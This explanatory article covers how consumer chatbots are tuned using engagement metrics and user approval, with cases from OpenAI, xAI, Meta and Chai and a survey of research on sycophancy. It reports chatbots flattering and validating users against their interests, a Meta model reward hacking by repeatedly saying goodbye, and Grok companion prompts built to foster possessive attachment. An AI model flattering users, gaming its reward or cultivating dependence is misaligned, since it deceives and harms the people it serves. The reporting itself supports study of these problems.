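# Engagement metrics and user wellbeing in the tuning of consumer AI chatbots

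## How consumer chatbots are tuned and who decides

A consumer chatbot is a conversational program that a company offers to the general public, usually free or for a monthly fee. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Its competitors include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text. The company can tune how warm the model sounds, how readily it agrees, and whether it ends an answer with a question that invites another message. This tuning continues after a model is released. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it added the model to ChatGPT in May 2024.

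Companies can choose between versions of a chatbot by comparing engagement metrics, which are measures of how much people use a product, such as daily active users, time spent or messages sent. They also track retention, the share of users who return after a day, a week or a month, and direct signs of approval such as thumbs-up clicks. Staff at these companies have warned that tuning on such figures produces flattery, emotional dependence and harm to minors, but their employers have sometimes overruled them.

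### From a pre-trained model to a release

Engineers begin with a pre-trained model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering a question until it goes through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a failed update, describes the steps in post-training.

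In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect prompts paired with ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and train the model to produce similar answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. This score is called a reward signal.

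OpenAI says it uses several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Each signal carries a weight, and the weights can change which answer scores highest. The company gives no formula, but a weighted sum shows the principle. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.66, even though the answers and their ratings haven't changed.

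A typical update bundles many small changes of this sort, which engineers test one by one and then combine. The combined candidate goes through a series of checks:

- Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model will be to real people.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. In spring 2025 the blocking ones mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on suicide and health, and it tracked faults such as deception mainly to follow progress. For models at the frontier of capability, and for risky new kinds of product, it added red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
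- The "vibe check" is OpenAI's informal name for hands-on testing by experienced staff. Model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the candidate at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. The company concedes that taste plays a part.
- In an A/B test, the company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, at choices between two answers shown side by side, and at patterns of use.

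The A/B test has a statistical advantage over everything listed above it. Each user gets a version at random, so if the groups are large enough, a difference in their behaviour almost certainly comes from the model. The test can show that version B brings more people back than version A, but not why, and a short test will miss any effect that builds up over months.

Accounts differ on the order of the last two checks. OpenAI lists hands-on testing before the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a different sequence for the April 2025 update. Engineers built many candidates, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on those before the hands-on testing, or "vibe check". If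 that is right, the designers were judging a version that users had already preferred, which would have made it harder to object.

### Sycophancy, emotional reliance and warmth

Sycophancy, one of the harms in dispute, is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, borrows an older description of a model that would "single-mindedly pursue human approval". In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets a testable standard for objective questions, which is that the facts in the answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question and whatever opinion they attach to it. On matters of taste, the company asks for constructive criticism. In one of its examples, a user submits a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and an answer that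 praises the imagery without mentioning the syllables counts as a violation.

Sycophancy includes more than compliments. OpenAI's account of its 2025 failure includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A chatbot is also being sycophantic if it tells a furious user that their anger is justified when it has only the user's side of a quarrel.

Emotional reliance, unlike sycophancy, describes the user's situation rather than the model's answers. It is an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other relationships or duties, or to harm the user's wellbeing. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes it from "healthy engagement" by looking for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of these things. By this definition, the hours someone spends with a chatbot don't show on their own whether that person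 is emotionally reliant. Someone could use a chatbot all day for work without such an attachment, while someone else could give up seeing friends to spend half an hour with one each night.

A warm tone need not make an answer sycophantic or cause reliance. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The answer OpenAI approves of is sympathetic, admits that nobody can predict her response, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. The answer it rejects is just as kind in tone but promises that she will forgive, which is a white lie. OpenAI bans white lies even where a polite person might tell one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the tension between the instructions to be warm and not to lie, and also draws the line at white lies. An answer can also be sycophantic without being warm,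 such as a curt "yes, correct" to a false claim.

Warmth and flattery are harder to separate in practice than in the examples. People tend to enjoy both, so a scoring system that rewards answers people like may increase both. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy is also only a default, which a user or developer can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI gives a higher status to the ban on pursuing its own revenue, which nobody outside the company can override.

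### Who takes part in a launch

The people involved in a launch decision track different metrics, and some track none. OpenAI developed its product side late. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, had worked at the consumer companies Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, and that colleagues from the research side asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for his team.

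Researchers and engineers judge an update first by whether it improves capabilities such as mathematics, science or coding, and they are reluctant to give up those gains even when the update also has a personality fault. Model-behaviour designers, who at OpenAI formed a team called Model Behavior, are responsible for the chatbot's tone. They judge it by the Model Spec and their own experience of how a good answer reads, so they usually report their findings as descriptions, such as a remark that a version "felt" off. Safety staff have tests with pass marks and can block an update over problems in their areas. Policy researchers consider how people are likely to use a chatbot and who is likely to be harmed. Gretchen Krueger, who did this work at OpenAI in 2020, asked one of its early models about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

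Executives have to weigh all this against the company's finances and its competitors. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A designer with a misgiving about tone has nothing as precise to weigh against that company-wide target.

OpenAI has not made public who has the final say on releasing a model. It describes an open process for the Model Spec, in which any employee may propose a change, people from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications contribute, and a broad group from several functions approves the final text. But the Model Spec is a statement of intended behaviour, and approving its wording is separate from approving a particular model for release. The company wrote only that "we" decided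 to launch the April 2025 update. Three months later, Georgetown Law listed the approval process and the identity of whoever authorised the release among its unanswered questions.

### Why companies want users to return

A company with subscriptions, investors and advertising has three separate reasons to care about retention, and they do not all encourage the same kind of use. Subscription income depends on whether users find the product worth renewing each month, not on how many hours they use it. A subscriber on a flat fee who sends twice as many messages pays the same but costs the company more, because large models are expensive to run.

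Investors care about growth, and OpenAI, valued at $500 billion in late 2025, needed billions more for staff, chips and data centres. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company therefore had to keep increasing the number of people who use ChatGPT and the number who pay for it. Losing existing users makes both harder.

Advertising gives chatbot companies another reason to prolong conversations. In January 2026 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the company would test advertisements in the United States for adults on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Higher tiers would remain free of advertisements. By May, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described plans to extend the pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The first format places an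 advertisement below an answer, so each additional answer creates another place to sell one. Simo wrote that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue. That commitment is clear, but it conflicts with an incentive the company did not have a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* notes that the search company Perplexity tried advertising but dropped it over concerns about user trust, and that Anthropic has marketed Claude as free of advertisements. Both companies still have an incentive to keep users engaged, because they need subscribers to renew.

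Retention is still a reasonable measure, because people stop using tools that fail them, and returning is harder to fake than a survey answer. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) makes this argument. It says that OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that the company tracks daily, weekly and monthly return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". On this view, it is a success when someone understands a set of lab results after five minutes and closes the app, and a better result than if it had taken longer.

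The argument is sound but incomplete, because people also return to things out of habit, loneliness or compulsion, and a retention figure combines all of these visits. A user who opens ChatGPT each morning to draft emails and a user who opens it each night because nobody else will listen both count as daily active users. Measuring return visits instead of session length does little to separate them, since a person attached to a chatbot is likely to come back every day. OpenAI's own definition of emotional reliance depends on what has happened to the user's relationships and obligations, which a log of visits does not record. In 2026 the company said it intended to avoid "non-beneficial time-on-site", but somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial.

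### The social-media precedent

Both sides of this dispute argue from the history of social media, where companies ordered each user's feed by predicting what that user would click, share or keep watching. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the advertisements (SiliconANGLE, 2026), made the critical case in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She wrote that Facebook once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy, and that those promises eroded under an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its stated principles but doubted that later ones would. She also charged that OpenAI already optimises for daily users, probably through flattery. She had worked on pricing and safety policy there for two years, but this charge rests on press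 reports and inference. OpenAI draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It says that time spent is not its goal, and in August 2025 it introduced reminders to take a break, which streaming services and social networks already used, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). Some of the same people are involved, too. Digiday reports that Simo launched advertising in Facebook's news feed and later led the Facebook app. The comparison is limited because a feed selects among posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes its answer for one user, who may have just confided in it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* adds that a language model's inner workings are far more complex than a feed's. These differences make a bias towards pleasing people harder to find, and perhaps more persuasive where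 it exists.

When usage rises but experienced staff say a model has become worse for people, a company has to decide which evidence to trust. OpenAI faced this kind of choice in April 2025, when it released an update that test users liked but some of its expert testers distrusted. It withdrew the update within days. The figures came from many people using the product for their own purposes, while the testers were few and could offer little more than an impression. Staff who overrule users on the strength of an impression may only be imposing their own taste. But the testers were also trained to notice faults that nobody had yet built a test for, which was a reason to trust them.

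## How usage figures and user approval enter training

User approval can enter during training, when engineers turn users' clicks and choices into a reward signal and train the model to score well on it. Usage figures enter later, when managers choose which candidate model to launch, and so affect which training methods the company keeps using. A company that uses both may select for the same quality during training and again at launch.

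### What companies count

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI cared mainly about whether a demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In 2023, Nick Turley brought in an audience-measurement firm, which introduced a different standard of success. That change helps explain why his research colleagues found the tracking controversial. OpenAI later bought the firm.

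OpenAI employees could follow the number of daily active users on internal dashboards. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI also tracked how much GPT-4o contributed to this number and advertised the results to staff in town-hall meetings and on Slack.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", but a dashboard of daily active users doesn't show whether the engagement is healthy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

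Suppose a company runs an A/B test with 50,000 people in each arm, and 60 per cent return within a week with the old version and 61 per cent with the new one. The new version has brought back 500 more people. Suppose it has also doubled the rate of mental-health crises from 0.07 per cent to 0.14 per cent, or from 35 people to 70. The example is invented, but the 0.07 per cent is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Any of the additional 35 who come back count as retained, and so count towards the new version's success. Even if all 35 had left for good, the new version would still have gained 465 returning users.

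The harm in this example is large enough to detect. The jump from 35 cases to 70 is about 3.4 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce, and the rise in retention is about 3.2. Anyone who counted crises would have seen the doubling as clearly as the extra visits. A smaller rise of a quarter, from 35 cases to about 44, would be indistinguishable from chance variation, and a test with 5,000 people in each arm would have only three or four cases per arm before any increase. Counting also requires a way to recognise a crisis in a conversation. If an automatic detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, it would produce about 50 false alarms in each arm, more than the number of real cases under the old version.

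### xAI's count of seconds

A daily count of active users includes each person at most once, however long they stay. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, adopted a metric called "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent conversing with Grok. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk promoted the metric in meeting after meeting after he left his government post in May 2025. Two people with knowledge of the meetings described the metric to the Post.

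Musk had used a similar figure in January 2024, when he posted a graph of the total time people spent on his social network X. Robison (2024) reported in Fortune that the seven-day average was 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours, and noted that the measure was an unusual choice for a platform. Heavy users affect total time far more than they affect a count of users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours adds as much time as 72 people who stay for five minutes each, so a team can raise the total by keeping its heaviest users longer, without attracting anyone new.

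Some of Grok's instructions fit that goal closely. The Post obtained source code from Grok's website that included the instructions for its companion characters. Ani, an anime-style character, was to be possessive and extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Other characters were to leave users wanting more and to add a question or a story whenever the conversation flagged. A company can tune a chatbot for time spent by writing a few paragraphs of instructions like these, without a new reward signal.

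The staff objections on record concerned sexual images rather than the metric itself. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make unlawful sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people doing similar work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Over roughly the same weeks, Grok climbed into the top ten free apps on Apple's store, and its average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72 per cent higher than in the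 same part of December.

It is harder to establish that the metric caused the change in content. Former employees told the Post that xAI had loosened its rules on sexual material as part of the drive for popularity, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the paper's detailed questions. The companion instructions are better evidence than recollections because they are documents, but they show only what xAI wanted the characters to do, not who ordered it or why. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, June 2026) describes a report that put sexual and other "not safe for work" uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Traffic is not the same as time, but if the figure is roughly right, a target that ignores what people are doing would have given xAI a strong reason not to restrict that use.

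### From a choice between two answers to a score

To train a model on approval, engineers need a number for each answer, including answers that no person has ever seen. They get it from a reward model, which is usually a second language model altered to output a score instead of text. The standard way to train one is to collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask someone which is better, and fit the scores to a formula published by the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

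P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A 1-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88 per cent.

During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair and incurs a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to narrow or reverse the gap. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can predict which of two new answers people would prefer. Engineers then use its scores as the reward signal for training the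 chatbot.

The formula does not account for why people choose an answer. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and clear, but one flatters the reader, and people pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores put that answer 0.41 points ahead. Training a chatbot on those scores gives it a slightly higher reward each time it flatters, just as it would for a real improvement that people preferred by the same margin.

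Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are simpler than comparisons between answers, but more ambiguous. The user rates one answer without seeing an alternative, so engineers train a classifier to estimate the probability of a thumbs-up. The classifier may attribute a click to the wrong cause, because a user who clicks at the end of a long conversation might be pleased with the last answer, pleased with an earlier one, or just in a good mood.

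This ambiguity reduces accuracy less than one might expect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) from Meta's AI group took a public set of paired answers from Anthropic and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. They labelled each remaining answer as good or bad and trained a reward model on these labels. It was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking answers than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. However, annotators had judged every answer in this data set, whereas real clicks come from the few users who choose to give feedback, and those users may differ from the rest.

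Developers then combine the approval score, whatever its source, with the other reward signals, as OpenAI did with thumbs data in its April 2025 update. A second invented example shows how much weight on approval it takes for a flattering answer to earn more reward than an honest one. The honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight given to approval and the rest goes to quality, the honest answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. These are equal when w is one third, so training favours the flattering answer when approval gets more than a third of the weight.

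The tipping point differs from one prompt to the next. It equals the honest answer's lead in quality divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead in approval, here 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4). On a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, the quality gap may be so wide that approval hardly matters. If somebody asks for an opinion on their poem or their quarrel with a sister, and both answers get the same quality score, the lead in quality is zero and any weight on approval makes the flattering answer win. An update can therefore change how a model talks to people about themselves without changing its results in science and coding.

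### Local user preference optimization at OpenAI

OpenAI collected far more comparisons from users than it could have bought from annotators. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. The company distilled these choices into training data by a method it called LUPO ("local user preference optimization"), people involved in the training told the Journal. One of them described the same two steps as above. Engineers first train a language model to match users' preferences in the comparisons, then put it into the training algorithm and "max out the score".

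There is a respectable case for training chatbots on signals from users. Han and colleagues argue that the judgements of annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers, may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Someone who asked for help with a cover letter is better placed than an annotator to know whether the answer helped.

Pre-release versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals scored hardly any better on internal evaluations of science and reasoning. But one of them did far better than OpenAI expected when the company placed it anonymously on LM Arena, a public site where visitors put the same question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. It also produced what one person who worked on it called a "wow" bump in daily active users.

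The Arena result was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because LM Arena asks people which of two answers they like better, as did the comparisons that supplied the training data. OpenAI's internal "win rate", the share of side-by-side comparisons in which users choose a given model's answer, came from similar tests. If people tend to choose flattering answers, that preference affects the reward signal, the win rate and the leaderboard, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the model has become more useful. The science and reasoning tests, which did not depend on user preference, showed little change. The growth in daily users was better evidence that people valued something about the model.

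Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make a model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o had been so popular. The Journal's sources for these warnings were anonymous, and its report doesn't give their wording or dates, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were or who decided against acting on them. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety systems. It kept using the method, and in December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff in his "code red" memo for "better use of user signals".

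### Rewarding replies and hearts

OpenAI has published no figures for LUPO. Chai and Meta have each described comparable systems they ran on live products, in enough detail to show how the systems affected the chatbots.

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the company's chatbots more engaging. Instead of paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of answers, they labelled answers using users' behaviour. In the simplest version, an answer was engaging if the user replied to it at all, while stricter versions required several further messages. Other labels recorded whether the user had pressed a button to generate a different answer or had given a high star rating. One weakness of the reply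 rule is that an angry correction counts as much as a delighted response.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels after ordinary dialogue data made it bland. It generated several answers to each message, four in the first experiments, and a reward model picked the one most likely to keep the user talking. This selection did not change the chatbot itself. Even a small reward model, with 124 million parameters and trained on 24 million examples, lengthened the average conversation by 50 per cent, although a change in its input format accounted for part of the gain.

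Irvine and colleagues regarded retention as the real commercial goal, but measuring it took thirty days, so they first screened versions by conversation length, usually over 12 hours. When a version beat the previous best, they split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for a month. Their best system increased conversation length by up to 70 per cent and retention by more than 30 per cent. The paper is an unpolished preprint that still contains an editor's note to add a line of discussion and gives the size of one dataset as "X M samples". GPT-J was also a weak model with plenty of room for improvement, so the percentages may not carry over to later chatbots. The paper does show that a crude signal, whether the user replied, was enough to bring more people back a month later.

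Meta trained the behaviour of its Meta AI assistant on users' reactions. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day answers that received a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up clicks was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down clicks with 7 per cent lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much each person used the product on the first day, but these are still correlations, and people who give hearts may simply be more likely to return.

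Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, or "Love Reaction". The team assembled a million examples, enriched so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a Love Reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. Han and colleagues suggest using the model to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They also found that the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

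The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, the team weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, with both scores based on expert annotators' judgements.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in Love Reactions | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
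| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The percentages for hearts come from an A/B test with about a million prompts in each arm, and they are large mainly because hearts are rare. The aggressive version received about 280 more hearts per million prompts than the baseline, and the moderate one about 97 more. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from less than 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

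The loss of helpfulness matters more for the larger dispute. Helpfulness fell by about 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one, even though hearts made up less than a quarter of the total weight in the aggressive version. Han and colleagues regard some trade-off as unavoidable, because effort spent on one objective is not available for another. The extra hearts came mostly from role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

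The model also started saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations that had barely begun, or repeated its farewell turn after turn to a user who had typed nonsense. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a surface feature that accompanies good answers instead of giving better ones. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

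Hearts correlated with retention, yet training on them made the chatbot quicker to end the conversation, which suggests that rewarding approval doesn't always make a chatbot try to keep its users talking. Han and colleagues give no retention figures for the three arms, so it is unknown whether more people came back. They suspected that the farewells might gain approval in the short term but reduce engagement in the longer term. Approval and engagement were correlated when users were behaving naturally, but that correlation may not hold after a chatbot has been trained heavily to increase one of them.

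### Training directly for engagement

Meta's other published system has engagement as its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the first publicly in July 2024 and had deployed eight more by the following spring. It tested each for seven days, giving the new version to a random tenth of users while another tenth kept the existing model.

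The team measured engagement in two ways. Breadth, which is close to a count of daily users, is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of engagement over the week, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Depth can mislead because it excludes inactive users. If a new version drove away its lightest users, depth would rise even though nobody was talking more.

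The table shows each version's change from the one it replaced. The last column gives the share of comparisons on real users' prompts in which the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (August 2024) | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) | 52.2% |
| V9 (September 2024) | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) | 53.6% |
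| V10 (September 2024) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 (October 2024) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 (November 2024) | +0.05% (unclear) | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 (February 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15 (March 2025) | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% | 55.7% |

"Unclear" marks a change that could easily be chance, because its 95 per cent interval includes zero. V12's fall in depth is a borderline case. Nie and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they say that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. Each measure rose in seven versions, but only six versions improved on both, and in four of those both gains were clearly larger than chance. That is still a strong record for week-long tests. The gains reflect new features as well as changes in conversation, since the characters began making images in V9 and started offering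 them unprompted in V10.

The team had the same clicks available as its colleagues working on Meta AI but used them more cautiously. It trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment, but decided against using any of them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it to the final, concrete answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this second bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, and it resembles the bias that produced the goodbyes in Meta AI. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, also attracted a different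 ratio of positive to negative clicks from others, so a classifier could predict clicks well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.

The team fitted the main reward to the judgements of trained annotators, using the same pairwise formula. It then generated several answers to a user's message, ranked them mainly by this reward, with the predicted chances of a reply and a thumbs-up as additional scores, and kept the best as examples for supervised training. Relying mainly on annotators filters out much of the noise in user behaviour, but the goal is still engagement, because the annotators were told to rank answers by how engaging they were.

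V12's failure confirmed the team's caution. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from users but only 43.7 per cent of the time on prompts from internal testers, and depth fell in the live test. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into kinds of answer that the reward model scored unreliably. It capped later win rates at 65 per cent, with 60 per cent as the ideal. According to the paper, subsequent versions kept to this limit, but its results show V14 at 68.1 per cent by one reward model and 64.0 per cent by a second. V14 also had the largest gain in breadth of any version, so the cap looks more like a rule of thumb than a strict limit.

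Correcting the reward model does not always remove an unwanted habit. In one experiment, researchers deleted every emoji from the chatbot's answers before scoring them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating its own earlier messages in the training conversations, so the researchers had to clean up those messages as well.

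A high win rate worried the team because it could signal a drop in engagement. That check would miss a version that raised engagement by flattering people, since its live results would look like a success. Meta had other safeguards, including automatic filters for unsafe messages and adversarial testing before each release. It also regularly measured needless refusals, length, emojis, repetition, preachy tone, failures to follow instructions and positive sentiment in the chatbot's answers. None of these tested whether the chatbot agreed with users when they were wrong, or whether people were coming to depend on it. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47 per cent in the first version to 63 per cent in the eighth, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement in quality.

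## What models learn when they are rewarded for approval

Researchers have tested whether rewarding approval makes chatbots flatter or manipulate their users, mostly in experiments with small models, simulated users or short conversations. These experiments are less realistic than a live product, but they make it easier to identify cause and effect.

### Agreement before any feedback

Approval-based training may not be the only cause of sycophancy, since a model could also learn to agree with people from the text it is trained to predict. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues asked models about contested topics such as politics and philosophy, and stated the user's view in the prompt. Large pre-trained models already tended to side with the user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model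 fitted to people's choices, neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. A year later, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pre-trained models and found little or no sycophancy.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that such results conflict partly because researchers have measured two behaviours under one name. They tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, first with no suggestion and then after a line such as "I think the answer is B". For questions the model had first got right, the team measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the suggested wrong one, and how much of that gap the suggestion removed.

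A model's certainty is distinct from its deference to the user. If the right answer leads by 3 and the user's suggestion reduces that lead by 2, the model keeps its answer, but if the lead is only 1, the same suggestion changes it. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, so a finished model may change its answers less often while still giving the user's claim just as much weight.

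Every pre-trained model deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to those of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Post-training widened the differences between sources in most model families but seldom reversed them. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the pre-trained model and its post-trained version ranked two kinds of suggestion in the same order.

The other behaviour appears when the user responds to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and most also abandoned some they had given with high confidence. They changed their answers even more often when the user suggested a specific wrong one, switching to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly.

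The second behaviour comes from post-training, but not always from training on people's preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest straight after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded only the letter each model chose, so they provide little evidence about open-ended advice.

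### What people's choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They took pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They also favored truthful answers. Training on this data can therefore encourage both truthfulness and sycophancy, which conflict when the truth contradicts what the user believes.

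Agreement is not always a fault, because a user who is right should prefer an answer that confirms it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority of human judges in 92 per cent of the 299 examples checked.

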